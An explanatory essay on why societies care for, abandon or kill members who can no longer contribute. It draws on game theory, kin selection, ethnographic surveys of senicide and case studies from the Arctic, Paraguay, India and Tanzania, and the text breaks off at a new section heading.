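# How human and animal societies treat members who can no longer contribute

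## Why is it hard to explain help for someone who cannot repay it?

In every long-lived social species, age, injury or illness leaves some members unable to feed or look after themselves. Human groups have nursed such people for years, but have also left them behind when the camp moved on, or killed them. Senicide is the killing of old people, or abandoning them to die, by their own family or group. Biologists, economists and anthropologists have tried to explain why groups care for their helpless members or abandon or kill them. Much of their work starts from theories of exchange, in which long care for a helpless person looks like a mistake.

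If a woman in a band of hunter-gatherers has a disease that may kill her and cannot gather food, carry water or mind children, somebody will have to feed her for months. In *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox*, the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1996) use a patient like this to show why such help is hard to explain. Nursing her takes a great deal of food and effort, and nobody can be sure that it will work. If she recovers, whoever fed her has a working partner again. If she survives but never walks again, or if she is simply very old, whoever fed her gets nothing back that would count as repayment in a theory of exchange.

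### Repeated exchange

Nisa, a !Kung woman whose life story Marjorie Shostak published in 1981, said of people who never shared with her, "I won't give anything to that person." *Neurocognitive Adaptations Designed for Social Exchange* (Cosmides and Tooby, 2005) opens with the passage. Nisa would have shared her food with someone who gave her something nice once in a while. Her rule is an example of reciprocity, which means helping a partner on condition that the partner helps in return.

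A simple game makes the condition exact. Two people meet again and again. At each meeting, each of them can pay a cost *c* to give the other a benefit *b*, where *b* is larger than *c*. After each meeting they meet again with probability *w*, so the expected number of meetings is 1/(1 − *w*). Suppose both play tit-for-tat, a strategy of helping at the first meeting and afterwards copying whatever the other person did last time. Each then gains *b* − *c* per meeting, or (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) in all. Someone who refuses to help from the start collects *b* once, from the partner's opening favour, and nothing afterwards. Helping is stable if

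(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) ≥ *b*, which rearranges to *w* ≥ *c*/*b*.

A helper gives up *c* today and gets back *b* only if he or she meets the recipient again, which has probability *w*. The favour is worth doing for the helper when *wb* is at least *c*.

Suppose *c* is 2 and *b* is 5, so the threshold *c*/*b* is 0.4. With a healthy partner and a *w* of 0.8, the two can expect five meetings and a total gain of 15 each. Someone who cheats once gains only 5, so both have reason to keep helping. Now suppose the partner is likely to die soon, and *w* is 0.2. The expected number of meetings drops to 1.25 and the gain from helping to 3.75, which is less than 5, so the healthy one does better by refusing. Suppose instead that the partner lives on but loses her strength, and the most she can return is worth 1. The threshold becomes 2, which no probability can reach, and the helper would lose 1 at every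 meeting even if the two were certain to keep meeting forever.

A short life expectancy does less damage to exchange than this example may suggest, because *w* depends on the time between favours. Someone with about a hundred days to live who swaps small favours every day has a *w* of about 0.99 from one favour to the next, well above the threshold. Only large favours with slow repayment, such as a winter of nursing in return for help next year, stop being worthwhile early. But when the partner can give back very little, even small favours stop being worthwhile. So the fall in *b* is usually the worse problem for the people discussed here, and months of nursing a dying or disabled person combine it with a low *w*.

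The condition also shows only that helping can last once it exists. A population in which nobody helps is stable too. Tooby and Cosmides point out that a lone reciprocator among people who never return favours gives something up with each first favour and gets nothing back.

### When the end is in sight

In the game above, nobody knows which meeting will be the last. Suppose instead that both partners know there will be exactly ten. *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2013) explains why they would then refuse to help in every round. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by refusing to help, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both helped. In round ten, refusing cannot affect any later round, so both players refuse. Both can foresee this, so nothing done in round nine can affect round ten, and they refuse in round nine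 as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction.

End-game defection means ceasing to cooperate because a partnership is about to end or because the partner has little left to give. By backward induction, the partners of someone who is clearly dying have a reason to leave her before the end, since each of them can see that the exchange will stop.

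People do not behave entirely as this theory predicts. In experiments, according to *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (2022), players start out more cooperative when the game has more rounds, and cooperation then falls as the game goes on. By the final round it is typically between 10 and 20 per cent, according to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which uses this figure for human players as a baseline for its tests of AI models. So the theory is wrong about the early rounds but roughly right about the last one. The minority who still help in the final round do so even though nothing later in the game can repay them. But these are laboratory games, very different from feeding someone through a winter, and it would be rash to infer from them how often people care for the dying.

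*Evolutionary games on graphs* describes one of several explanations for the early cooperation. If each player thinks there is some chance that the other is not perfectly rational, even a perfectly rational player can gain by cooperating, provided that the game is long enough or the chance high enough. The 2013 paper on the finitely repeated game raises the related question of what a player should conclude about an opponent who cooperates in the first round, when backward induction implies that no rational opponent would.

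The *Optimin* paper looks instead at the worst that can happen to a cooperator. In a game of a hundred rounds in which mutual help pays 3 per round, two players who help each other until someone defects in the last round have each earned 297 by then, nearly three times what they would have earned by refusing throughout. A player cheated in the last round loses little by comparison. As the rounds run out, though, less remains to be gained, and at some point the guaranteed payoff from cooperating falls below that from defecting.

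All of these accounts explain why people cooperate when they will interact many more times, but they do little to explain why anyone would help a person who will have no later chance to repay them.

### Better partners, and relatives

So far the helper has had only one possible partner, but a real camp has others. This adds a second pressure, partner choice, which means choosing whom to cooperate with and leaving partners who offer less than the alternatives.

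Suppose an ageing woman's return falls from 5 to 3, while the cost of helping her stays at 2 and *w* stays at 0.8. The threshold rises to 2/3, which is still below *w*, so reciprocity still favours helping her, and a helper with no other partner should continue. But the helper's net gain is 1 per meeting with her and 3 with a younger neighbour who returns 5. If the helper has time for only one of them, the neighbour is the better choice, even though the older woman has never cheated and is still worth helping.

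*Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma* formally models this kind of choice. Its players track how well they have done against each of the others, use that record to rank possible partners by expected payoff, and may refuse offers. Making an offer can lower a player's payoff, for example through the shame of being refused, and a player who neither makes nor accepts offers also loses a little. Players judge each offer separately and can accept many at once, so they compete less for partners. Tooby and Cosmides assume stiffer competition. A hunter-gatherer has limited time and energy, so she has a limited number of what they call friendship niches, and time spent with one associate leaves less for others. Under these conditions, cheating may not be the main danger, because a person who keeps every bargain can still lose her friends to better companions.

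Relatives have a reason to help that needs no repayment at all. William Hamilton's rule, in the simple form that *Evolution of Cooperation* gives, is that natural selection favours help between relatives when

*rb* > *c*.

Here *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* the benefit to the recipient, both measured by their effect on reproduction, and *r* is their genetic relatedness: 1/2 for full siblings or for parent and child, 1/8 for first cousins. With the same numbers as before, helping a full sister meets the condition (half of 5 is 2.5, more than 2), but helping a cousin does not (an eighth of 5 is about 0.6). This way for help to evolve is called kin selection. In the textbook example, a sterile worker ant serves the queen, a relative who passes on the genes they share.

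Kin selection may explain help for a sick child or a young sister, but it is less obvious that it explains help for the old. The benefit in Hamilton's rule is extra reproduction, and food cannot help a woman past childbearing have more children of her own, though she may still help to raise other people's. Leo Simmons, in *Aging in Primitive Societies*, was sceptical on broader grounds. Whether or not parents care for children by instinct, he wrote, no evidence supported the idea that biology guarantees old people the care of their descendants in the same way.

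### The banker's paradox

Tooby and Cosmides combined these pressures in a comparison with banking. A banker has limited money and must lend it where it will make a profit. The people who need a loan most are also the worst credit risks, so people complain that banks lend only to those who do not need the money. They call this the banker's paradox and argue that our ancestors faced a version of it with food and care instead of money, because a hunter-gatherer was least attractive as someone to help when she most needed it.

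Tooby and Cosmides argue that a mind built by natural selection to handle exchange should weigh a partner's ability to repay as well as her willingness, and whether this partnership will bring more benefit than the ones it rules out. The helper's investment is lost if the partner dies, becomes permanently disabled, leaves the group or suffers a lasting fall in social standing. If her trouble makes such an outcome more likely for her than for other possible partners, they expect selection to favour "hardhearted abandonment".

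Need alone does not deter helpers. If a person on the bank can reach a drowning woman with a branch, the rescue takes almost no effort and restores her at once to full usefulness. It is also worth far more to her than the same effort would be to someone on dry land. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that she may even be a *better* investment than a person who is safe. By contrast, nursing a patient for months takes a great deal of time and effort, and the result is uncertain.

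Illness, injury and bad luck in foraging were frequent, and help at such moments could decide whether a person lived, so evolution probably favored ways of attracting it. Tooby and Cosmides think that the ability to attract help in a crisis may have mattered more for survival than a slightly better trade in good times. They propose that people could attract this help by becoming irreplaceable. In their example, Z gives her associates larger benefits than Y does, but others in the group could supply what Z provides, while nobody else nearby can supply what Y provides. When trouble comes, the associates may save Y and abandon Z.

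The earlier example shows why this could work. Suppose a helper loses 6 in total by nursing a patient, and that if the patient recovers, the helper can again expect five meetings with a net gain of 3 each, or 15. If nobody can take the patient's place, the helper on average at least breaks even when the chance of recovery is 0.4 or higher. If a substitute worth 5 in total is available, saving the patient adds only 10, and the chance has to be at least 0.6. If the substitute is as good as the patient was, saving her adds nothing, so the helper loses by nursing her however likely she is to recover.

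Tooby and Cosmides derived seven traits that people should have if this argument is right. People should want others to value them for their individuality, notice which of their attributes are hard to find elsewhere, cultivate unusual skills, and lead others to believe that they have such attributes. They should also seek out groups in which they are indispensable, avoid groups that can easily do without them, and be jealous of anyone who begins to offer the same things they do. Tooby and Cosmides wrote that they knew of no experimental studies of these traits. They relied instead on everyday observations, such as praise for people as irreplaceable and complaints about anonymity in mass society. These observations fit the hypothesis, but they would also fit many others.

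The Center for Evolutionary Psychology, their research group in Santa Barbara, has since cited fieldwork by the anthropologist Lawrence Sugiyama. According to the Center, his work shows that foragers commonly suffer illness and injury so severe that others must provide for them for long periods, and a 2003 paper he wrote with Scalise Sugiyama shows that foragers cultivate special talents to become hard to replace. These findings support the premise and one of the predictions, but they do not establish whether irreplaceable people actually receive more care when they fall ill.

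Tooby and Cosmides also suggest how small attachments could grow. If one person has a stake in another's survival, she will help in a crisis, which makes her valuable to the other person. Each then has more reason to protect the other, and a weak preference can become a deep friendship. They argue that people remember so vividly who helped them in bad times because true friends are hard to tell from fair-weather friends while life goes well.

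Irreplaceability explains why friends help each other through a crisis, but it is a much weaker explanation of help for someone who will never recover. It protects a person only while she still has the thing that others cannot replace, or can get it back. A hunter who breaks his back loses his value as a hunter, however rare his skill was. If he also knows the routes or speaks the neighbours' dialect (both examples Tooby and Cosmides give of what makes someone a good associate), that part of his value survives the injury. Someone who has lost her strength and her memory has neither kind of value, and she can no longer help her friends, however fond of them she is. If people care for her anyway, they must have another reason. They may be repaying what she gave before, since there is some field evidence that foragers repay past generosity in sickness, or following a rule under which each generation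 supports the one before it and expects the same treatment later.

### Two distinctions

Evidence of care is hard to interpret without separating temporary from permanent incapacity. A forager with a fever or a broken arm has stopped contributing only for now, so feeding her can be an investment, while a paralysed forager has stopped for good. Reciprocity between long-term partners would predict care in the first case, so a record of someone nursed back to health is weak evidence that the same group would have kept her alive with no prospect of recovery. Helpers often cannot tell the two cases apart at the start, and care that begins with a reasonable hope of recovery may continue after that hope is gone.

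Ethnographers distinguish between intact old people, who still work and look after themselves, and decrepit old people, who cannot. Age in years is a poor guide to which group someone belongs to. *Status of Older People* reports that old age in tribal societies typically begins in the fourth or fifth decade of life, and that its most common marker is a change in social or economic role. Infirmity and senility rarely mark it. Many people considered old are therefore still net producers, meaning that they acquire more food than they eat, and a theory of exchange can readily explain why they are respected.

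A society's treatment of old people can change sharply when they can no longer work. The textbook chapter *The Perception and Experience of Aging* describes societies that respect healthy old people, and sometimes venerate them as priests with insight into the world after death, but regard the frail as a burden. Some of these societies abuse their frail old people, leave them to die, kill them in ritual sacrifice or expect them to kill themselves. A report that a society "respects the old" may therefore describe only how it treats the healthy.

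## How common was the killing or abandonment of old people?

According to the two best-known surveys, between a fifth and a third of traditional societies killed some of their old people. The researchers relied on ethnographies, the accounts that anthropologists and other visitors wrote of a people's way of life, so their percentages are the share of societies for which someone reported killing. They don't measure the share of old people who died that way, which could be very small even in a society that had the custom.

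### The two surveys

Leo Simmons published the earlier survey in 1945 as *The Role of the Aged in Primitive Society*. He took 71 peoples from around the world, including hunters, herders and farmers, and marked each feature of their lives as very important, somewhat important, present but unimportant, or absent. He left a gap where he had no information.

Simmons later wrote in *Aging in Primitive Societies* that he had found reports of old people customarily being killed by violent means in nearly a third of the 71 groups, or about 22. He found reports for only about half of these groups that the death brought the old person any particular honour. He called neglect and abandonment "fairly frequent" but gave no comparable number for them. He also thought that every group had probably abandoned its helpless members at some time, but this is a guess, since most of these peoples left no written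 history to check it against.

Anthony Glascock, working partly with Susan Feinman, made the later survey, also from a worldwide sample. Jay Sokolovsky summarises the results in *Status of Older People*. Glascock found killing in about one-fifth of the societies and some form of nonsupportive treatment in 84 per cent. That 84 per cent includes societies that also supported their old people. Few societies had a single way of treating them, and Glascock commonly found support and death-hastening treatment (killing, abandoning, or withholding food and care) in the same society. Death-hastening treatment fell mostly on the decrepit, who could no longer look after themselves.

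The two figures for killing, "about one-fifth" and "nearly a third", could differ by chance alone. If exactly a quarter of all traditional societies killed old people, a random sample of 71 would usually show a share between 15 and 35 per cent, a range that includes both figures. The difference may also come from the choice of societies, or from what each researcher counted as a custom.

Simmons's own data also suggest that some societies both respected old people and killed them. *Cultural Transmission, Property Rights, and Treatment of the Elderly* (Baker and Jacobsen 2024, revised February 2025) converts his four marks into scores from 3 (very important) to 0 (absent). Respect for old men averages 2.81 across the 63 societies with data (for old women, it averages 2.29 across 51), so at most 12 of the 63 can have scored below 3. If we add the eight societies without data, at most 20 of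 the 71 lacked the top score, while about 22 had reports of customary killing. So at least a couple of societies that killed old people also had the top score for respecting old men, and the real number is probably much larger.

### Where old people fared better

The economists Baker and Jacobsen used Simmons's data as background to a model of how parents teach children to look after the old. They combined the features in his data into a few indices. The index of good treatment adds scores for respect, distinction, and support from family, sons-in-law and the community. They measured how strongly this index was associated with others across the 71 societies.

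| Index | Correlation with good treatment |
|---|---|
| Old people's knowledge and advice | 0.43 |
| Old people's direct production (such as childcare, farm work and trading) | 0.38 |
| Old people's titles (such as chief, elder or judge) | 0.36 |
| Old people's social and ritual roles (such as priest or shaman) | 0.21 |
| Openness of the economy (private property, trade and money) | 0.05 |

A correlation of 0 means that two things have no straight-line relationship, and a correlation of 1 means that they rise together perfectly. The first three correlations are statistically significant and the last two are not. The significant ones are moderate, and even the largest, 0.43, accounts for only about 18 per cent of the variation in good treatment. The estimates are also imprecise because they are based on 71 cases. The true value behind the 0.38 could plausibly be from about 0.16 to 0.56, and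 the 0.05 is compatible with a weak relationship in either direction.

This pattern agrees with a series of worldwide statistical studies, reviewed by Philip Silverman and described by Sokolovsky, in which old people were treated well where they had administrative duties or gave advice. Supernatural powers protected them less reliably, because people who believe that an old woman can transform things by magic may also fear her. This might be why ritual roles do less well than advice in the table, although the gap between 0.21 and 0.43 is small enough to be due to chance.

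Pamela Amoss and Stevan Harrell predicted more generally in 1981 that the position of old people depends on what they contribute, less the burden they place on others, and on how far they control resources that younger people want. According to Sokolovsky, nobody had tested the whole formula on a large sample of societies. The correlations mainly address the first part. Baker and Jacobsen have no index of the burden old people place on others, and their index of openness describes the economy as a whole. Old people may own nothing even in a society with markets and private land, so the correlation of 0.05 is not evidence that property failed to protect those who had it.

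A more serious problem is that Baker and Jacobsen counted every missing value in the index of direct production as zero, the same score a society gets when a feature is known to be absent. The index adds up 22 features. The best documented, old women's care of infants, has data for only 47 of the 71 societies, and one feature has data for just two. They evidently counted missing values as zero in the index of good treatment too, since it has a value for all 71 societies although none of its ten features has data for more than 63.

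The link between contribution and good treatment may well be real, but some of its apparent strength could come from differences in how much ethnographers wrote. Suppose that old people work equally hard and are equally respected in two villages, but one village's ethnographer wrote a chapter on old age and the other's hardly mentioned it. The first village would score high on both production and good treatment, and the second would score low on both. Across many such villages, the two scores would be positively correlated even if work had no effect on treatment. The only index in the table that does not describe old people, the openness of the economy, is also the one with a correlation close to zero, which is consistent with this explanation.

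Even if the correlations are accurate, they have little to do with killing. None of the ten features in the index of good treatment concerns killing or abandonment, so a society that honoured its elders and later left them to die could still score well. The old people who traded, minded children or sat as judges were mostly those who were still capable, and the correlations don't show what happened to them ten years later.

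### What the counts cannot show

In both surveys, a society where people killed one old man during a famine may count the same as one where they killed most of the helpless. There were few old people in any case. Sokolovsky reports that only about 3 per cent of people in a tribal village were over 65, or six in a village of 200. If one of them becomes helpless every two years and the village kills half of those who do, there will be one killing every four years on average, and an anthropologist who stays for a year will probably not see one.

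It can also be hard to say what counts as hastening a death. Simmons wrote that few people in these societies became completely helpless and that almost none stayed that way for long. If someone stopped eating and died within a week, relatives may have withheld food, or the person may have been unable to eat. An observer who arrived afterwards would have had to rely on the family's account.

An ethnography that does not mention killing is only weak evidence that there was none. The anthropologists Maxwell and Silverman complained that most ethnographies mention old people only in passing, if at all, and then in very general statements. A reader of such books, they wrote, gets the impression of a population of mature men, with women and children at the edges. Killings could therefore have gone unrecorded, especially where people had reason to conceal them from outsiders. So could a great deal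 of ordinary care, since a visitor is more likely to write down that a family left a grandmother behind in the snow than that another family fed theirs every day for six years. Unrecorded killings would make the surveys' figures for killing too low, while unrecorded care would make care look rarer than it was without changing those figures.

Few observers saw a killing, so many reports must rest on what the observers were told. Anja Schulte reviewed the sources on native North America in 2001 and criticised them for relying on hearsay and copying earlier writers without credit. If a traveller writes down a rumour and two later writers repeat it without naming him, a researcher counting reports may mistake them for three independent confirmations.

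The societies in a survey are not independent cases either. Neighbouring peoples borrow customs from each other, and peoples with a common ancestor may inherit the same ones. If five Arctic groups in a sample inherited a practice from one ancestral group, a survey counts it five times, although it arose only once. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. It makes the percentages less certain than they would be if the societies were independent. The correlations are also less certain, because the usual significance tests assume independence. Maxwell, writing separately, called Simmons's book "methodologically faulty", though he still thought it suggested some of the causes of good and bad treatment.

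Longer lists do not solve these problems. In 2023, Raimund Pousset counted 162 ethnic groups that had practised senicide, drawing on several earlier collections, including those of Simmons and Glascock. His list shows how widely people have reported the practice, but we cannot work out how common it was without also knowing how many groups researchers had examined and found not to practise it. The list may also repeat any mistakes in the earlier collections.

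The percentages also don't show why people killed or abandoned the old. Simmons believed that both practices began in dire necessity, and that groups then added rituals and promises of rewards after death, so the custom could outlast the shortage that had produced it. This is plausible, but a practice could be marked "present" whether the group was starving or had plenty to eat and was following tradition. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to know how much food the group had at the time of each death.

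### When a legend passes for a custom

Some of the most famous forms of senicide were probably never customs. Japanese legends describe *ubasute*, in which people carried an infirm or elderly relative up a mountain, or to some other desolate place, and left them there to die. There is no evidence that this was ever common. Swedish folklore describes the *ättestupa*, a cliff from which old people supposedly jumped or were thrown, but at least one researcher has argued that this practice never existed.

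The Serbian legend of *lapot* shows how a story can come to be accepted as ethnographic fact. In 1918 T. R. Georgevitch wrote that families in the highlands of eastern Serbia killed their aged parents with an axe or a stick and invited the whole village to attend. In some places, he wrote, they first put corn mush on the victim's head so that the corn would seem to be the killer. He suggested that the custom originated in tales about the region's Roman forts, whose commander was said to have ordered every man over fifty killed because such men were no longer of military value.

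In 1999 Bojan Jovanović argued that Georgevitch and other early scholars had mistaken a myth for reality, even though all this detail makes the account sound like a description of something people had seen. In the well-known story behind the myth, a grandson hides his grandfather to save him from being killed. After a bad harvest the old man knows how the village can survive, the grandson brings him home, and people learn to respect the old for their knowledge. The moral is that killing the old was a mistake, which makes sense only if the villagers once did it, so anyone who tells the story also seems to be testifying that their ancestors had the custom. An ethnographer who asks whether people in the district used to kill their parents may therefore get an honest "yes" from someone who knows only the story.

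People may also interpret physical evidence to fit an existing legend. Korean folklore tells of *goryeojang*, the abandonment of infirm old people during the Goryeo dynasty. Scholars have traced the tale to Chinese and Japanese stories. Tombs from the period often contain a small rice pot, and people who dug up these pots took them as proof that families had left the old there with a last meal, but the pots could just as easily have been ordinary gifts to the dead.

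People also find such stories easier to believe about foreigners. The historian Tim Parkin collected eighteen cases of senicide that people in the ancient Mediterranean believed in. Two were Greek, one was Roman, and fifteen concerned other peoples. In one of the Greek cases, the islanders of Keos, besieged by Athens and short of food, voted that everyone over sixty should drink hemlock. The story survives in many versions. The word "senicide" itself comes from a report of this kind. The explorer Harry Johnston introduced it in 1889, when he wrote that the ancient Sardinians considered it a sacred duty to club their elderly relatives to death or make them jump from a cliff.

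These legends are a reason to check each report of senicide, but they do not show that every report is false. In Tamil Nadu, in southern India, families reportedly still kill dozens or perhaps hundreds of elderly relatives a year, although the practice is illegal. Schulte criticized the North American sources but thought they contained some good evidence of killing, and she regretted that careless scholarship had made that evidence harder to use.

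## Who was abandoned or killed, by whom and when?

Individual cases can show who the victim was, who made the decision, whether food was short at the time and whether the victim agreed, details that worldwide percentages leave out. The evidence ranges in quality from one traveller's story about a blind hunter to a statistical study of 65 murders.

### The Inuit and their neighbours

In the early 1920s the explorer Knud Rasmussen, who was partly of Inuit descent and spoke Greenlandic, asked the Netsilik of Arctic Canada how they treated their old people. When hunting was poor, Netsilik families moved camp repeatedly. Men and women helped the dogs pull the sledges, which were too heavily loaded for anyone to ride. Old people bent with rheumatism walked behind and usually arrived after the others had finished building the snow houses. In *Netsilik Eskimo*, Rasmussen wrote that he made exhaustive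 enquiries and found only one case of heartlessness.

An old woman called Kigtaq travelled with her daughter Terigssaq and her son-in-law Arfeq. She often failed to catch up and had to sleep out on the ice in midwinter without a warm coat. She did not want to die, and people told Rasmussen that "life was still sweet to her". She was still alive when he passed through the area, and was on another long journey.

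A man named Samik explained why Arfeq did not do more. Arfeq had been so unlucky in hunting that he could barely clothe his wife and children. They came first, Samik said, because they were more closely related to him and, unlike a worn-out old woman, had their lives ahead of them. Arfeq had only two dogs, and if he went back for her in the evening, he might not reach the seals' breathing holes in time the next morning, and his family could starve. Other people in the camp thought Arfeq should at least give her better clothes or a place on the sledge. Samik's reasons resemble those in the theories of exchange and kin selection. He did not mention what Kigtaq's daughter, Terigssaq, wanted.

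Among the Iglulik, another Inuit people, Rasmussen found a clear duty to care for the helpless, which passed to the whole village if someone had no close relatives. But people sometimes left the old behind on journeys, especially women who could no longer do useful work. He blamed heartlessness in some cases and scarcity in others, when a hunter could not feed even his nearest kin. The Iglulik thought abandonment shameful. In their stories, a miracle usually saves the abandoned person, and those who left her die a cruel death. The Ethics of Suicide, an online archive at the University of Utah, reprints this account along with many others from the Arctic.

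Two of these, which Julian Bilby published in 1923, describe deaths on Baffin Island. Seorapik, a woman in her eighties, could no longer carry a pack on the long journey inland to the deer hunt. The villagers would have left her plenty of food, but she would have spent weeks almost alone, with wolves and bears nearby. She told her son that she would rather die before they left. He agreed, the villagers helped, and her family stayed close by and talked to her until she died. Nandla, a hunter in early middle age, had gone blind and depended on his relatives for food and clothing. After a spell of bad weather and poor hunting, he begged to go out with the hunters again. His relatives agreed and used the trip to kill him without warning.

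Bilby's stories need more caution than Rasmussen's. Bilby heard about Nandla from a witness, but he also describes what Nandla was thinking as he sat outside his snow house, and he insists that the killing was neither treachery nor murder. He may have the main events right even if he supplied many of the feelings himself. If so, this kind of killing was not limited to the old, since Nandla was still fairly young.

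The most detailed evidence on people who asked to die comes from St Lawrence Island, between Alaska and Siberia, whose Yupik people are related to the Inuit. Alexander Leighton and Charles Hughes published a study of suicide there in 1955, using accounts collected in 1940, and *The Ethics of Suicide* reprints part of it. According to an abstract on suicideinfo.ca, the study drew mainly on three men's accounts and covered 15 deaths in full and 29 in fragments.

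On St Lawrence, people who wanted to die asked their relatives for help. The relatives usually refused and tried to change the person's mind, but they had to agree if the person kept asking. The most common reason was physical sickness. Other reasons were grief, despondency, and a belief that a man could save a sick son or grandson by dying in his place. Most of those who died were old men, but men in their most productive years sometimes died to save someone else. A count of all these deaths would therefore overstate how many old people died because they had become a burden.

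A relative who carried out the killing alone had to stay indoors for twenty days under strict taboos, which one islander considered a kind of punishment. When several relatives shared the killing, none of them had to do this. The islanders apparently thought killing a relative was wrong even when the relative had asked to be killed.

On the nearby Diomede Islands, a hunter told the anthropologist Edward Weyer that when he was about twelve, he had killed his father. His father, who was failing and felt he no longer contributed his share, had asked him to do it. This account is unusually direct because it comes from the killer. Weyer added that a family member always carried out such killings, so that nobody could suspect a blood feud. This may help explain why the killers were so often relatives, who have the most reason to protect a person according to the theory of kin selection.

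Researchers disagree about how common these deaths were, even within a single people. Diamond Jenness, who studied the Copper Inuit during a 1913–1918 expedition, could remember hearing of only one suicide, by a man who feared revenge for a crime. Rasmussen visited the same people a few years later and wrote that those who wanted to die often got a relative to help. Asen Balikci argued in 1970 that most of the suicides explorers reported among the Netsilik resulted from recent upheavals, including emigration and the arrival of firearms, which disrupted older ways of hunting. The Inuit seem to have rarely left old people on the ice to die except during famines, and the last known case was in 1939.

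### Voluntary death among the Chukchi

Among the Chukchi of northeastern Siberia, old or terminally ill people could ask close relatives to kill them. Willerslev (2009), in *The Optimal Sacrifice*, interprets these deaths as ritual sacrifice, distinct from ordinary suicide. Waldemar Bogoras, who wrote the classic ethnography of the Chukchi, spent long periods in Siberia in 1895–1897 and 1900–1901 (Krupnik, *Waldemar Bogoras and The Chukchee*).

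Willerslev also writes that in ordinary Chukchi sacrifice, a person usually offers a substitute for his own life. In descending order of value, the substitutes include a female reindeer, a male reindeer, a sausage made from reindeer fat, a wooden model of a sausage and, at the minimum, a stone. In his view every sacrifice imitates giving up one's own life, so someone who chose to die would be giving what the substitutes stand for.

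Leighton and Hughes report a Chukchi belief that all kinds of misfortune would follow if someone asked to die and then changed their mind, unless that person made a heavy sacrifice to an important deity. This matters for consent because a sick old man who asked for death on a bad day may still have felt bound a week later by his offer to the spirits. If his relatives feared that the misfortune would reach them too, they had a reason to hold him to it.

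At Indian Point, a settlement on the Siberian coast whose people were related to the St Lawrence islanders, custom allowed relatives to refuse a person's first two requests to die, but not the third. At least on St Lawrence, a person could withdraw such a request. In at least two cases there, people killed dogs after a withdrawal, presumably as a substitute for the person.

### The Ache of Paraguay

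The northern Ache lived entirely by hunting and gathering in the forests of eastern Paraguay until the 1970s, when they made peaceful contact with outsiders. Before then, they reportedly killed some of their old people, particularly women, when food was extremely scarce or the band was under pressure to move.

Regular seasonal hunger is unlikely to be the main explanation. Researchers who measured what the northern Ache ate on later foraging trips found that their calorie intake changed little over the year, and knew of no other foragers whose nutrition depended so little on the season. But by then the Ache lived mainly at a mission and went into the forest from there, so these measurements may not reflect bad years in the earlier period.

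The need to move may have mattered more. In a mobile band, a sick or injured person often has only a short time to recover before the others must leave. Slave traders and enemy groups also pursued the Ache well into the twentieth century, and a band running from armed men could not wait for someone who walked slowly. Between 1959 and 1978, according to DOBES, deforestation, attacks by Paraguayan colonists and epidemics forced the Ache onto reservations. Some of these killings may therefore have been due as much to persecution as to the ordinary life of foragers.

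### Thalaikoothal in Tamil Nadu

In southern Tamil Nadu, some settled families kill elderly relatives, a practice called *thalaikoothal*. They do it at home, and some tell other relatives beforehand. Many people quietly accept it as mercy killing and few complain to the police, so nobody has a reliable count.

Some of the victims reportedly ask to die. But in early 2010, an 80-year-old man learned that his family planned to kill him and overheard them discussing how to divide his land. He escaped and took refuge with another relative. After newspapers exposed the practice in Virudhunagar district that year, officials set up teams to monitor old people there.

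The man seems to have been in danger because he owned land. He was fit enough to escape, so neither helplessness nor poverty explains why his family wanted him dead. Social acceptance also makes such killings hard to detect, because a family that kills for an inheritance can call it mercy, and neighbours who believe this have no reason to report a crime.

### The killing of old women as witches in Tanzania

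Among the Sukuma of western Tanzania, people have killed many old women they accused of witchcraft. The government counted 3,072 killings of accused witches in the region between 1970 and 1988. About 80 per cent of the victims were women, and the median age was between 50 and 60. Residents and anthropologists say relatives and neighbours are usually responsible. Officials reported 1,622 arrests in the 1970s and 1980s but only seven convictions.

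*Poverty and Witch Killing* (Miguel, 2005) tested whether a sudden loss of income makes these murders more likely. Miguel used the weather, which villagers cannot control, rather than comparing rich villages with poor ones, because something else, such as bad local government, could make a village both poor and violent. In 2001 and 2002, his interviewers asked officials throughout Meatu district which years had brought droughts, floods and murders. The usable data covered 67 villages from 1992 to 2002 and included 65 witch murders and 68 other murders.

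His main method compares each village in bad years with the same village in other years. In its simplest form the equation is

*M* = *α* + *γR* + *ε*.

Here *M* is the number of witch murders in a village in a given year, and *R* is 1 if there was a drought or flood and 0 otherwise. Each village has its own *α*, which covers everything about it that stays the same over time, and *ε* is the remaining variation. The coefficient *γ* is the number of extra murders in a year of extreme rainfall, which Miguel estimated at 0.085. The average over all years was 0.09 murders per village, so this corresponds to about 0.075 in ordinary years and 0.16 in years of extreme rainfall, roughly twice as many.

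In the one year for which Miguel had income figures, extreme rainfall was associated with a fall in income of about a quarter. Extreme rainfall had no visible effect on other murders, so a general breakdown of law and order is an unlikely explanation. Miguel also found no increase in witch murders from epidemics, which did not reduce income. If families were simply looking for someone to blame, epidemics should have led to more witch murders too, since the Sukuma believe that witches can cause disease.

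These results are uncertain. The value of *γ* could be anywhere from 0.003 to 0.167. When Miguel removed changes that affected all the villages in the same year, *γ* fell to 0.056, an estimate that could be due to chance. His data are also compatible with an increase of up to about 0.065 murders in an epidemic year, so the scapegoat explanation remains possible. And he relied on officials to remember both the weather and the murders for up to ten years, although their memories of the weather agreed fairly well with a rain gauge in the seven villages where he could check.

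Even if the estimate is right, extreme rainfall explains only a small part of the killing. About 130 of the village-years in his data, or 18 per cent, had a drought or flood. At 0.085 extra murders each, they account for about 11 of the 65 murders, and the other 54 or so would have happened anyway.

Families also seem unlikely to have killed because they were about to starve. Even the poorest households could often afford maize, according to Miguel, and many of the murders took place in June and July, when the new harvest was starting to come in. But about three-quarters happened in the hungry half of the year, from February to July, so food may still have mattered. When he surveyed 182 local people in 2004, 95 per cent said accused witches were commonly blamed for a death, while only 5 per cent mentioned drought. Miguel suggests that people under economic pressure may find it easier to believe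 an unproductive relative is a witch, and that this belief then helps them justify killing her.

Nearly all the victims Miguel had details for were women, and their average age was 58. Most lived with other people, and almost all had relatives in the village. There were about as many old men as old women, but the men had more protection. Many sat on the council of male elders, which gave their households political influence, and they usually still lived among their brothers and childhood friends, while women had moved to their husbands' villages when they married. Miguel did not record whether the victims could still work, and at 58 many of them probably could. These murders may therefore resemble the abandonment of helpless people less than the victims' ages suggest.

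The victims did not consent. One 70-year-old woman fled after a grandchild whispered that the family was about to kill her. After three years of living near a railway station, she said she still loved her family but could not go back to certain death.

### A people who said they left nobody behind

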